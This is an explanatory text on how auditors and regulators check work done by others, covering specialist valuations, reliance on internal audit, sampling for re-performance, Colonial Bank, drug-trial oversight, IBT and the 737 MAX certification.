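Assumptions about the company's plans need the same checks as any other statement of intent. Suppose the appraiser added $400,000 to annual income because the company says it will turn the basement into offices. The auditor considers the company's track record, its reasons for the plan, its budgets and board minutes, whether it has the money, whether the law or a contract prevents the conversion, and whether anyone else whose help it needs has committed to the project. At a 5% yield, the extra income adds $8 million to the valuation, so including a plan the company can't fund could overstate the property's value by more than twice materiality.

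The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate significant assumptions in combination as well as individually. If the right yield is 5.1%, the building is worth $117.6 million, $2.4 million less than the company's figure. If instead the right income is $5.9 million, it is worth $118.0 million, or $2.0 million less. Neither error is material alone, but together they reduce the value to $115.7 million, a material difference of $4.3 million.

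For critical accounting estimates, the auditor also learns how managers analyzed the effect of changing their assumptions. If managers only considered yields up to 5.1%, but nearby buildings have sold at yields of 5.5%, the auditor would have reason to ask more questions.

### Comparing the conclusion with other evidence

After checking what went into the valuation, the auditor considers whether the result supports the figure in the accounts and fits the rest of the evidence. If it does not, or if the specialist's work is too weak to rely on, the auditor has to do more work.

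Disclaimers in the specialist's report affect this judgment. One commenter told the PCAOB that disclaimers are so common that auditors may have no choice but to accept them. According to the PCAOB, a report will generally not be enough to support a fair value in the accounts if the appraiser writes that the values do not indicate the fair value of the assets. But the auditor can still use a report that says the calculations used information from management, because the auditor has to test that information anyway.

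The specialist may also have a conflict of interest involving someone other than the company. For example, a bank's auditor might read an appraisal of property that secures a large loan and discover that the appraiser has a substantial financial interest in the property. The PCAOB does not require auditors to search for conflicts of this kind, but an auditor who finds one must consider how it affects the appraisal.

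Small differences in the same direction can add up to an important one. If the company owned ten such buildings and used a yield of 4.95% for each when 5.0% was the better figure, each would be overvalued by about $1.2 million. Each overvaluation might pass as a reasonable difference of opinion, but together they total $12.1 million. The PCAOB's estimates standard therefore requires auditors to look for bias across all of a company's estimates as well as in each one.

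### How much evidence is enough

The four factors on the PCAOB's sliding scale determine how far the auditor takes these checks. The risk of material error and the importance of the specialist's work determine how much evidence the auditor needs, and the specialist's skill and the company's influence over the specialist determine how much evidence the work can provide.

Two appraisals in the same audit can need different amounts of checking, even if the appraisers are equally skilled and used the same method. A mortgage lender, for example, keeps appraisals of the properties that secure its loans. If a single large loan is worth only what its property would sell for, the PCAOB expects the auditor to examine the appraisal closely. The appraisal for one of many small loans needs less scrutiny if borrowers rarely default and the loans are small compared with the value of the properties.

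An auditor who plans to test the company's estimate mainly by making a separate estimate relies less on the company's specialist, and so has less of the specialist's work to evaluate.

### Three routes for auditing an estimate

Checking the specialist's work is only one way to audit the building's value. The PCAOB allows auditors to test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination. It does not rank them, but expects the choice to reflect how the company made the estimate and, if the auditor tested the company's controls, how well those controls worked. An auditor's reasons for preferring one way depend on what each requires.

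| Route | What it means for the building | When it is preferable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Check the appraiser's data, method and assumptions | The company keeps good records and its specialist is skilled and open about the work | The auditor starts from the company's figure and may not look far beyond it |
| Build an independent estimate | Have the auditor's own appraiser value the building, or apply a yield from independent data | The auditor doubts the company's specialist or cannot see enough of the method, and good outside data exist | The result may be a wide range, or may repeat the company's errors |
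| Use later events | Compare the valuation with the price if the building is sold soon afterward | Someone buys the same asset shortly after the date of the accounts | Conditions may have changed, and often there is no such event |

An auditor making an independent estimate may use some of the company's data, assumptions or methods, but then has to check the borrowed parts. An auditor who takes the income of $6.0 million from the company and finds a yield independently has tested the yield but not the income. If the rent list behind that income is wrong, the auditor's estimate will be wrong by nearly the same amount as the company's, and the two figures may still agree closely.

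Auditors often end up with a range of values. The PCAOB says the range may include only reasonable outcomes and enough evidence must support it. Yields from 4.5% to 5.5% would give values from $109.1 million to $133.3 million. That range is eight times as wide as materiality, so a company could overvalue its building considerably and still be within it. Better evidence might narrow the yields to between 4.9% and 5.1%, but the values would still span $4.8 million. Audit work can't remove all the uncertainty for an asset like this, because some of it comes from the market.

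A later sale can resolve much of the disagreement. If the company sells the building in February for $111 million, the buyer has accepted a yield of about 5.4%, and the company's 5% at December 31 looks optimistic. But the sale is evidence about December only if conditions were similar. Interest rates may have jumped in January, or the largest tenant may have left. Such changes are more likely the longer the time between the valuation and the sale.

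An auditor's own specialist can help with any of this work. Under the PCAOB rule for hired specialists, the requirements depend on the task. If an appraiser builds a separate estimate for the auditor, the rules for independent estimates apply. If the appraiser instead reviews the valuation by the company's specialist, the checks of data, method and assumptions apply.

### What inspectors find

In its February 2025 paper, the PCAOB staff described several ways auditors had failed to carry out these checks. In the plainest case, an auditor put the company specialist's report in the audit file and did nothing else to evaluate it. Some auditors recognized that an estimate was risky but did not perform suitable tests. Others assessed the risk without considering information, in the company's annual filings or elsewhere, that conflicted with their assessment or the specialist's report. Some also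 worked in areas they did not understand without bringing in a specialist.

In a more understandable failure, the auditor tested the financial data and learned how the specialist's main methods and assumptions worked, but did not test important nonfinancial data, such as an oil company's geological and engineering measurements or the list of employees in a pension calculation. Accountants are familiar with prices and payments, so they may overlook a wrong date of birth or well measurement that changes the estimate as much as a wrong price would.

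The staff did not report how often each failure occurred, and inspectors' findings are not a survey of all audits. The older findings in the 2018 release suggest that hiring a second specialist does not prevent every failure. Some auditors ignored contradictory evidence their own specialist had found, or left the specialist's concerns unresolved.

The 2025 paper also describes better practice. Some firms use a table to compare the company specialist's significant assumptions and conclusions with related information elsewhere in the accounts, and investigate any differences. An auditor doing this would notice, for example, if the appraiser assumed every tenant would stay while the bad-debt estimate assumed two would fail. Some firms also list all the assumptions and methods behind an estimate and assess the risk of each.

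It is too early to say how far the 2018 reform has improved audits. According to the PCAOB's *What Was Changed*, some effects may take several years to appear. The staff published an interim analysis in 2022, using surveys, interviews and statistics, and the PCAOB is still considering when to do a fuller review.

### Miller Energy

The best-known failure of this kind involved Miller Energy Resources, which hired KPMG as its auditor in 2011. The year before, Miller Energy had bought oil and gas properties in Alaska for less than $5 million and valued them at about half a billion dollars. KPMG gave the accounts an unqualified opinion.

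The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the firm and the partner in charge, John Riordan. The SEC (2017) found that they had not properly assessed the risk of taking on this client or properly staffed the audit. They knew facts that should have made them seriously doubt the valuation, but did not adequately address those facts. They also did not notice that the valuation counted some fixed assets twice.

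This is like paying $1.2 million for the office building and reporting it at $120 million. The low price alone did not prove the valuation wrong, because a buyer can get a bargain, especially from a desperate seller. But a hundredfold difference needs a very convincing explanation, and an auditor can ask for one without being a petroleum engineer. A check of the valuation's inputs should also catch errors like the double counting.

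KPMG agreed to pay $6,233,999, which consisted of all its audit fees from Miller Energy ($4,675,680), $558,319 in interest, and a $1 million penalty. Riordan agreed to a $25,000 penalty and a suspension from auditing public companies, and could apply for reinstatement after two years. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC had charged Miller Energy with accounting fraud in 2015, and the company settled. The SEC's page *In the Matter of Miller Energy Resources, Inc., et al.* reports that the SEC set up a Fair Fund in the case in February 2022 and that KPMG and Riordan had paid in full.

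In 2018, the PCAOB cited the order against KPMG as one of several cases in which auditors allegedly broke auditing standards when using specialists' work. Even the older, lenient rules required auditors to do more work when a specialist's finding looked unreasonable.

### Why auditors miss contradictions

Experienced auditors can miss a contradiction like this for reasons that have little to do with technical skill. In a notice about the estimates standard, the SEC warned that auditors may anchor on management's figure, adjusting too little from it, and may give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor who starts with $120 million and looks for support will probably find some, because several buildings did sell at yields near 5%.

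Research on auditors points the same way. In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to learn why audits of estimates still went wrong after firms and regulators had spent heavily on improving them. They describe these audits as verification of management's numbers and connect the practice to institutional pressures. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how common a problem is, but these auditors knew the work well.

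Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, tested a possible remedy. They analyzed the errors that auditors make and concluded that auditors needed to think more broadly and use information from more sources. In an experiment, they then put auditors into a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh the options before settling on one, and found that this made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates. If a change in mindset helps, at least some of the failures do not come from a lack of valuation expertise. However, an experiment removes much of the deadline and client pressure of a real audit, and that pressure may be part of why the problem persists.

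### Can auditors judge work they could not do?

Some commenters on the PCAOB's 2017 draft thought its requirements were too demanding. They argued that auditors are not appraisers or geologists and may not be qualified to evaluate a specialist's methods and assumptions. They wanted to keep the old rule's narrower duties and its statement that an auditor is not expected to have the expertise of another profession. Some members of the PCAOB's advisory group agreed that auditors may have to rely on certain specialists.

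The PCAOB accepted that auditors lack the specialist's expertise but still required them to evaluate the specialist's work. It noted that some firms were already doing so. Auditors can generally get much of the information they need to judge an assumption, such as market data or the company's own plans, from the rest of the audit. An auditor who needs more has to consider bringing in a specialist.

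The reply is convincing for errors that a comparison can reveal, such as Miller Energy's valuation, the appraiser's missing sales, and the conflicting assumptions that the same tenants will stay and go bankrupt. It is less convincing for errors within the specialist's own field. If a geologist misreads a rock formation, the resulting estimate may still agree with the market data, the budget and last year's figure, so an accountant comparing them could find nothing wrong.

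For those errors, the PCAOB relies on auditors to recognize when they need a specialist of their own. The staff's 2025 findings show that some do not. Those who do must still review the second specialist's work with the same lack of expertise. A second specialist makes the mistake more likely to be caught, since two geologists working for different sides would both have to misread the rock for it to go unnoticed. The improvement is smaller if both learned the same method from the same textbook, or if the second sees only the data that the first chose.

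## Using internal auditors' work and choosing how much to repeat

Auditors bring in specialists mostly for work they cannot do themselves, whereas an outside (external) auditor could nearly always do the work of internal auditors. Internal auditors check, for example, whether a second manager approved large payments and whether the goods in a warehouse match the records. The external auditor can repeat as many of these checks as time allows, so the main decision is how many and which ones to repeat.

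Suppose a wholesaler has 50 branches. Its internal auditors run four tests at each branch every year, 200 in all, and report the results to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. If the external auditor could use those results, they would need to make far fewer branch visits. But the internal auditors work for the wholesaler, so they lack the independence required of the external auditor.

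### Three conditions for using internal audit

The international rule is the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). It never obliges an external auditor to use internal auditors' work. An auditor who wants to do so must first evaluate three things:

- whether the internal audit department's place in the organization, and the company's policies, support its objectivity
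- whether the department is competent
- whether it works in a systematic and disciplined way, including quality control

To judge objectivity, the auditor looks at who has power over the internal auditors. Their position is strong if they report to the audit committee, which also oversees their hiring and pay. If the wholesaler's head of internal audit reports to the chief financial officer instead, the IAASB considers that a significant threat to objectivity, though other safeguards, such as direct access to the committee, may reduce it enough. Internal auditors should not have conflicting duties, such as running a branch. It is also a bad sign if managers restrict what internal auditors may tell the external auditor.

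Competence depends on the whole department as well as its individual members. Two excellent internal auditors may be too few for 50 branches. The external auditor also considers the internal auditors' training, professional qualifications and knowledge of the company's accounting rules.

The third condition separates internal audit from other checking inside a company. A disciplined internal audit department has written procedures, plans its work, keeps records and reviews its own quality. A branch manager who checks the payments every Friday, by contrast, is operating one of the company's controls. The external auditor can test whether that control works, but cannot treat the manager's findings as internal audit work.

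If the department fails any one of these conditions, the external auditor may not use its work. High skill cannot make up for inadequate protection from management, or vice versa. Above these minimums, the IAASB treats both as matters of degree.

A company can also hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, and the same conditions apply. The IAASB sees a particular danger if the same firm also does the external audit, because the audit team might be less skeptical of its colleagues' results than of another firm's. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, bars firms from doing both internal and external audits for the same client.

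### Why reliance shrinks as judgment and risk grow

Even a good department's work has limited uses. Under ISA 610, the external auditor must do more of the work directly if the work requires more judgment, if the risk of a material error is higher, or if the department is less objective or less competent. The IAASB gives no formula for this. For the wholesaler, the result might look like this:

| Area | Judgment and risk | What the external auditor might do |
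|---|---|---|
| Approval of routine payments | Little judgment, low risk | Use most of the internal tests and repeat a few |
| Stock counts | Little judgment, but the goods are valuable and easy to steal | Use the internal auditors' work at some branches and attend the counts at others |
| Allowance for customers who will not pay | Much judgment, high risk | Use internal checks of invoice dates, but evaluate the allowance directly |

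Judgment matters because it makes a wrong conclusion harder to recognize. Two people checking the same payment form for a second signature will usually agree, but they may reasonably disagree about how many customers will fail to pay. An internal auditor who leans toward management's view can therefore produce a biased estimate without making an obvious mistake.

For risks that need special attention, the IAASB lets external auditors use internal auditors' work only for procedures that involve little judgment. Unless the risk is low, internal auditors' work alone is unlikely to be enough. External auditors must always make some decisions themselves, including how risky each area is, whether the tests were sufficient and whether significant estimates are reasonable.

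The external auditor also has to consider the total effect of relying on internal audit. Using the internal tests might be reasonable in each of ten areas, but using them in all ten could leave the external auditor doing too little of an audit for which they alone are responsible. The external auditor must tell the board in advance how they plan to use the internal auditors' work.

### Checking the work and repeating part of it

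The external auditor starts by discussing the planned work with the internal auditors. They may agree on timing, sample sizes and how large an error must be to matter. These discussions can also reveal problems the external auditor would not otherwise hear about, such as a suspected fraud at one branch.

The external auditor then reads the internal audit reports and evaluates the work as a whole, checking whether the internal auditors planned, supervised and documented it properly, got enough evidence, and drew conclusions that follow from that evidence. The external auditor can interview the internal auditors, watch them work and read their files, and has to do more of this where judgment or risk is high.

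ISA 610 also requires the external auditor to re-perform some of the work. The IAASB considers re-performance more persuasive than interviews, observation or reading files. The auditor is more likely to re-perform work in areas with higher risk or more judgment, and does not have to do so in every area.

To re-perform internal auditors' work, the external auditor normally examines the same items they did or, if that is not possible, enough similar items. The two methods can reveal different problems. Suppose the internal auditors reported that all 40 large payments they examined at a branch had a second approval. If the external auditor checks the same 40 and finds three without one, the report was wrong. If the external auditor finds three unapproved payments among 40 others, the control is unreliable, but the internal auditors may have reported their own 40 correctly.

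After these checks, the external auditor has to reconsider whether the department meets the three conditions. An invented result, for example, could cast doubt on the department's objectivity and therefore on all 200 tests.

### How the US rules compare

US auditors follow AS 2605 in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. The standard first applied to audits of periods ending after December 15, 1991. The external auditor assesses the internal auditors' competence and objectivity. When assessing competence, the auditor considers procedures, supervision and the quality of working papers, but a disciplined approach is not a separate condition. One sign of objectivity is a policy that keeps internal auditors away from areas where a relative has an important job, or where they recently worked or will soon work.

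AS 2605 requires external auditors to do more of their own testing as the size of the amounts, the risk of error and the subjectivity of the evidence increase. If an amount is material and either the risk or the subjectivity is high, the external auditor must do some direct testing, even if internal auditors have already tested the amount. The PCAOB's examples include significant estimates and transactions with related parties, such as the company's directors. For less material amounts with low risk or little subjectivity, such as the existence of newly bought equipment, the external auditor may decide that direct testing is unnecessary.

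The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a separate standard for audits of a company's internal controls, also lets the external auditor use tests by other employees, or by outsiders working for management or the audit committee. The more competent and objective these people are, the more of their work the auditor can use, but the auditor can use none of it if either quality is low. As the risk associated with a control rises, the auditor has to do more of the work on it personally.

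| | ISA 610 | AS 2605 | AS 2201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | Financial statements | Financial statements | Internal controls |
| Whose work the auditor may use | Internal audit, in-house or outsourced | Internal auditors | Internal auditors, other employees, and outsiders working for management or the audit committee |
| Conditions | Objectivity, competence and a disciplined approach | Competence and objectivity | Competence and objectivity |
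| Checking by repetition | Re-perform some of the work, on the same items if possible | Test some of the work, on the same items or similar ones | AS 2605 also applies |

The greater freedom under AS 2201 makes some sense because companies often have employees outside internal audit who test controls. But an accounts clerk who tests payment controls may report to the manager who runs them. The PCAOB expects people whose main job is testing or compliance to be more competent and objective than other staff.

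In its comments on the PCAOB's strategic plan for 2026–2030, the IIA, the internal auditors' professional institute, urged the PCAOB to take a clearer and more consistent position on the relationship between internal and external audit.

### Direct assistance and the British ban

Under the rules above, internal auditors do their own work for the company and the external auditor decides afterward whether to use it. Internal auditors can also carry out audit procedures under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review, which auditing standards call direct assistance. For example, the wholesaler's external auditor might give two internal auditors a list of 500 unpaid invoices and ask them to check the dates.

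The IAASB allows direct assistance where national law does. Before it starts, the company must agree in writing not to interfere, and the internal auditors must agree to keep certain matters confidential and to report any threat to their objectivity. The external auditor must then supervise them more closely than the audit firm's own staff and check some of their work against the underlying evidence.

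Internal auditors may not make significant audit judgments or do high-risk work that needs more than limited judgment. In the IAASB's example, an internal auditor could check how long customers' bills have been overdue, but could not decide whether the company's allowance for bad debts is large enough. Internal auditors also may not test work that they took part in and that their own department reports on. The external auditor must keep control of letters asking customers to confirm what they owe, since someone inside the company could otherwise change the replies.

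Britain bans direct assistance. FRC (2013) announced the ban for audits of periods ending on or after June 15, 2014, saying that investors and others expect external auditors to be free from threats to their independence. Under the FRC version of ISA 610, the ban also applies to auditors of overseas subsidiaries if the group's auditor relies on their work. British auditors can still use work that internal auditors have done for the company.

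Accountants quoted in Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* (2013) objected that internal auditors' help was not a "real threat" to independence and that company stakeholders had not been worried about it.

The case for the ban on direct assistance is that it has a company employee perform part of the audit itself, whereas a finished internal test is evidence from the company that the external auditor evaluates. Accountancy Age's *Internal auditors banned from engagement teams* (2013) reported the concern that people who are not independent would be doing some of the audit. The external auditor does have more control over direct assistance than over work the internal auditors did months earlier, and close supervision reduces the danger of a biased result, but supervision does not make the employee independent.

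Whether that justifies a ban depends on how much one values the appearance of independence. The IAASB's limits already keep internal auditors away from the judgments where bias would do most damage, and the FRC's announcement did not cite an audit that had failed because of direct assistance. Unlike the FRC, South Africa's regulator, IRBA, permits direct assistance under the IAASB's conditions and checks compliance through inspections. Britain has considered extending its ban to independent checks of companies' sustainability reports, according to the Chartered IIA, the British internal auditors' institute.

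### What a partial repeat can detect

None of these standards sets the number of tests to repeat. Probability can help with that decision.

Suppose the wholesaler's internal auditors misreported 10 of their 200 tests. They recorded a pass although the control had failed. The external auditor, who does not know this, picks 20 tests at random and redoes them. The other 180 stay unchecked, so the chance that any particular misreported test escapes is 180 out of 200. If it does, 179 unchecked places remain among the other 199 tests, and so on through all ten:

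chance of missing all ten = 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 34%

The auditor therefore has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. To keep the chance of missing all ten below 10%, the auditor has to redo 41 tests, since redoing 40 leaves that chance at 10.1%.

The answer depends heavily on how many tests the internal auditors misreported:

| Tests redone at random | Chance of finding at least one if 10 are misreported | If 5 are misreported | If 1 is misreported |
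|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 66% | 41% | 10% |
| 41 | 91% | 69% | 21% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

If five tests were misreported, the auditor would have to redo 74 to bring the chance of missing all five below 10%. If only one was misreported, the auditor would have to redo 181, which is nearly all of the tests.

A clean sample is thus good evidence against widespread misreporting, but it can easily miss a rare case. If the internal auditors had misreported 26 of the 200 tests, or 13%, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. An auditor who redoes 20 tests and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 13% of the tests were misreported.

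If the external auditor finds a misreported test, they should first find out why it happened. One misreported test in a sample of 20 suggests about ten in the full 200, although the true number could easily be much lower or higher. The cause may matter more than this estimate. A misread date may be an isolated mistake, but if the internal auditor invented the result, the external auditor has reason to check everything that person did.

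The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every misreported test when redoing it. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of them, the chance of catching a single misreported test with a sample of 20 falls from 10% to 8%. A missing signature is fairly easy to recognize, but misreporting is harder to recognize in work that involves judgment or that gives different results from run to run, as some AI evaluations do.

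### Choosing the critical tests deliberately

Random selection gives every test the same chance of being repeated, even though some tests matter far more than others. Suppose the wholesaler's two largest branches hold half its stock. The internal auditors ran four tests at each, so eight of the 200 results cover half the stock. If the internal auditors misreported one of those eight, an auditor who redoes 20 tests at random has a 10% chance of picking that one.

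The auditor could instead redo all eight and pick the other 12 at random from the remaining 192. That would certainly include any misreported test at either large branch, but would be less likely to include one at a smaller branch. If the internal auditors misreported ten tests, all at smaller branches, the chance of including at least one would fall from 66% to 48%. Redoing 28 tests, the eight critical ones plus 20 random ones, would raise it to 68%.

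The auditor needs the random tests to estimate how common misreporting is outside the eight deliberate choices, since the large branches may have better staff or closer supervision. The auditor should also keep the selection secret until the internal auditors have finished, because anyone who knew which branches would not get a second visit could report false results there without being caught.

Neither kind of selection can reveal a test that the internal auditors should have run but did not. To find such a test, the auditor has to start with the company's important accounts and check which test covers each one.

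### Colonial Bank

One allegation about the failure of Colonial Bank centered on missing tests. The bank, based in Montgomery, Alabama, had more than $25 billion in assets, according to Carrier Management (2018). It closed on August 14, 2009, after a fraud by its largest mortgage customer, Taylor, Bean & Whitaker (TBW), was discovered. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that took over the bank, sued the bank's external auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and Crowe Horwath, an outside firm that provided its internal audit.

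The FDIC's *Complaint* (2012) describes how the fraud worked. Colonial bought shares in home loans from TBW and expected to be repaid when investors bought the loans. With help from two Colonial employees, TBW "sold" loans to Colonial that did not exist, already belonged to someone else or had little value. From about December 2004, the conspirators moved the fraud into the Assignment of Trade (AOT) facility, through which Colonial bought shares in pools of loans. The bank's software tracked individual loans but not pools, so fake pools were easier to hide. By the end of 2007, the AOT balance was about $1.5 billion, and the FDIC estimated that 40% of the trades were bogus.

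Colonial's parent company hired Crowe to identify and test the bank's important internal controls. The FDIC alleged that PwC planned to use some of this work in its 2007 audit after reviewing Crowe's testing plan and independently verifying part of the testing. For the AOT facility, PwC decided to rely on Crowe for every walkthrough, in which an auditor follows a transaction from its start to the accounting records. But according to the complaint, Crowe never tested any controls specific to the AOT facility. Crowe's files contained no sign of such tests, and PwC did not notice this when it reviewed Crowe's work. PwC then concluded that the controls were effective and reduced its own tests of the AOT balance.

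If the allegation is right, PwC would not have exposed the gap even by redoing all of Crowe's tests. A list of major accounts and the relevant tests for each would have shown $1.5 billion with no tests listed.

Crowe might have passed a check of its competence and objectivity. It was an outside accounting firm, and the FDIC accused it of negligence, not of taking part in the fraud. Even after assessing the people who do the work, auditors still need to check that they did it.

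The FDIC also criticized the tests PwC did perform. PwC's main test was to ask TBW to confirm the entire balance, which meant relying on the company that was committing the fraud. PwC had planned to verify the loans behind the AOT balance, but dropped this step after managers said the lending division had never had a loss. It also accepted a list of 107 trades, worth more than $584 million, that TBW had supposedly repaid in January 2008. The head of the lending division, one of the conspirators, had prepared the list, and PwC did not check any of the trades against supporting documents.

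The bank employees would have made the fraud harder to detect by falsifying the bank's records. But they had less control over outside investors, who could have said whether they had agreed to buy the loans. Checking a small sample of trades with investors might have been enough to reveal the fraud. If 40% of the trades were fake, five chosen at random would have included at least one fake about 92% of the time.

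The court never decided what happened in the 2007 audit. In December 2017, after a trial without a jury, it found PwC negligent in its audits for 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008. That trial did not cover the 2006 and 2007 audits because the FDIC had kept its right to a jury for those years. FDIC (2018), a filing on damages that cites the court's decision, lists PwC's failures in the 2003 audit. PwC did not design the audit to detect fraud, did not understand the assets it was auditing and did not adequately test whether they existed. It had noted in 2002 that fraud by mortgage lenders had caused the industry's largest losses. PwC would have uncovered the scheme if it had followed up on illogical dates in the bank's 2003 and 2004 reports.

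The fake AOT trades totaled $1.473 billion when the bank closed, according to the same filing, and the conspirators stole all but $229 million of that after the 2003 audit. The FDIC asked for $625.3 million in damages, and PwC argued for at most $306.7 million. The court awarded damages in July 2018. PwC later settled for $335 million, and Crowe had already settled for $60 million, the FDIC announced. One FDIC board member opposed the PwC settlement because it included no written admission of liability, according to the FDIC's *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP (PWC) for Accounting Malpractice* (2019).

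## How drug and aircraft regulators use the maker's own tests

Drug and aircraft regulators also base their decisions on tests they did not run. In the United States, drug companies run the trials that show whether their drugs are safe and effective, and Boeing does much of the testing of its own planes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the drug companies' evidence itself, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a plane meet the rules.

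### How the FDA checks a drug trial

A large trial can take years and involve thousands of patients, so the FDA does not repeat it. Instead, before the trial begins, the company developing the drug (the sponsor) must send the agency a protocol, a plan that sets out who can take part, what doses they will get and what the researchers will measure. The sponsor must also file later changes to the plan.

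Filing the protocol in advance makes it harder for the sponsor to pick the best-looking result afterward. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, such as pain or sleep. If the sponsor tries ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if the protocol names pain as the main measure, the sponsor can't quietly replace it with sleep.

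When the sponsor applies for approval, it hands over data on individual patients as well as averages, so FDA statisticians can repeat the sponsor's calculations or try different ones. In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients take a drug, 200 take a placebo, and 40 of those on the drug quit early. The sponsor reports that 96 of the remaining 160 improved, or 60%, compared with 100 of the 200 on the placebo, or 50%. If the 40 quit because the drug made them ill, it would be fairer to count them as failures. The drug's success rate then falls to 96 out of 200, or 48%, slightly worse than the placebo's. The FDA can discover this without treating any new patients. Auditors could use transcripts of an AI model's test runs in a similar way.

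Reanalysis can't show whether the data are genuine, so the FDA also inspects some trial sites. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains that inspectors visit hospitals and other sites to examine the protocols, records and facility. They can check whether a patient's hospital chart matches the data the sponsor submitted. Sites that enrolled many patients or reported unusually good results are natural choices for inspection, much like the wholesaler's largest branches.

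Inspections have their own weaknesses. GAO also found that the FDA has limited ability to cite serious deficiencies in a common type of study supporting generic drugs. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*, an article on GAO's findings, reports that the numbers of inspections and inspectors had fallen since 2017. Some inspectors were frustrated that the FDA's drug center downgraded the ratings they recommended. Enforcement also falls mainly on the doctors who run trials at individual sites. They received all ten warning letters the inspection program issued in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

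A sponsor that knowingly gives a federal agency false data commits a crime. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, disqualify a doctor from testing new drugs, or stop reviewing a company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Companies usually test a drug or chemical on animals before it reaches people. In the early 1970s, many of them sent this work to Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all those done in private US laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023).

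Many of IBT's results were worthless. Its staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording the change. A laboratory assistant testified that his supervisor, Paul Wright, made up rats' weights when the records were missing. IBT's largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, also influenced the wording of the reports. In 1975, a Monsanto manager objected to a draft that described one chemical as "slightly tumorigenic" and asked IBT to write instead that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later went back.

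Rosner and Markowitz have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so they are not neutral, but the criminal case supports the main points of their account. The FDA found inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976 and began examining the laboratory's other work. In 1983, a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two others of fraud.

Repeating one of IBT's two-year rat studies would have taken another two years, but anyone who asked to see the original weight records would have learned much sooner that some did not exist.

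FDA inspections in the 1970s found problems with other safety studies. The FDA says it issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules on December 22, 1978, and that they took effect in June 1979. The rules make one scientist responsible for each study and require a written protocol. Staff must record data promptly, sign and date each entry, and leave the original readable if they correct it. The laboratory must keep its raw data, and a quality unit separate from the study's staff must inspect the work. If a laboratory refuses an FDA inspection, the agency will not consider its study in support of an application.

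Good Laboratory Practice rules make results traceable, but they can't fix a poorly designed experiment. If a chemical causes tumors in 5% of rats, a perfectly documented study of 20 rats still has a 36% chance of finding none. ENSSER, a European scientists' network, argues that the rules do not guarantee scientific quality and that they leave testing to industry and the laboratories that industry pays.

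### How the FAA delegates decisions to manufacturers

A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for its manufacturing process, and an airworthiness certificate for the individual plane. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that US aviation agencies have used private individuals to help with this work since the 1920s. Since 2005, the FAA has delegated much of it to whole companies under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program.

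Under this program, a manufacturer sets up a unit of employees who examine designs, tests or finished planes and decide whether these comply with FAA rules. In making these decisions, they legally represent the FAA and are supposed to act independently of their employer. The FAA can review and reverse their decisions, and can withdraw the delegation at any time. This resembles the direct assistance that Britain bans in financial audits, because a company's own employees do part of the outside body's work.

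The FAA's main reason for delegating work is a lack of staff. In 2021, its certification service had about 1,350 employees to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40. The FAA also argues that delegating routine work lets its experts concentrate on new technology and the most important safety questions.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

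The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affected the plane's stability. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

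The FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing in September 2016. Boeing had changed the design of MCAS six months earlier. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA received its first full explanation of how the system worked.

People inside Boeing had known for years some of what the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four unit members knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013, a unit member agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function,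 because Boeing feared that calling it new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training.

The rules did not require Boeing to share the simulator result. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had serious gaps. It also found that the ODA structure did not give Boeing's unit members enough independence.

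Boeing had evidence of this problem before the crashes. In its 2016 survey, 39% of the unit members who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 found no violations of the FAA's rules on undue pressure. The audits may have been right about the rules, but anyone who read only their conclusions would have missed much of what the survey found.

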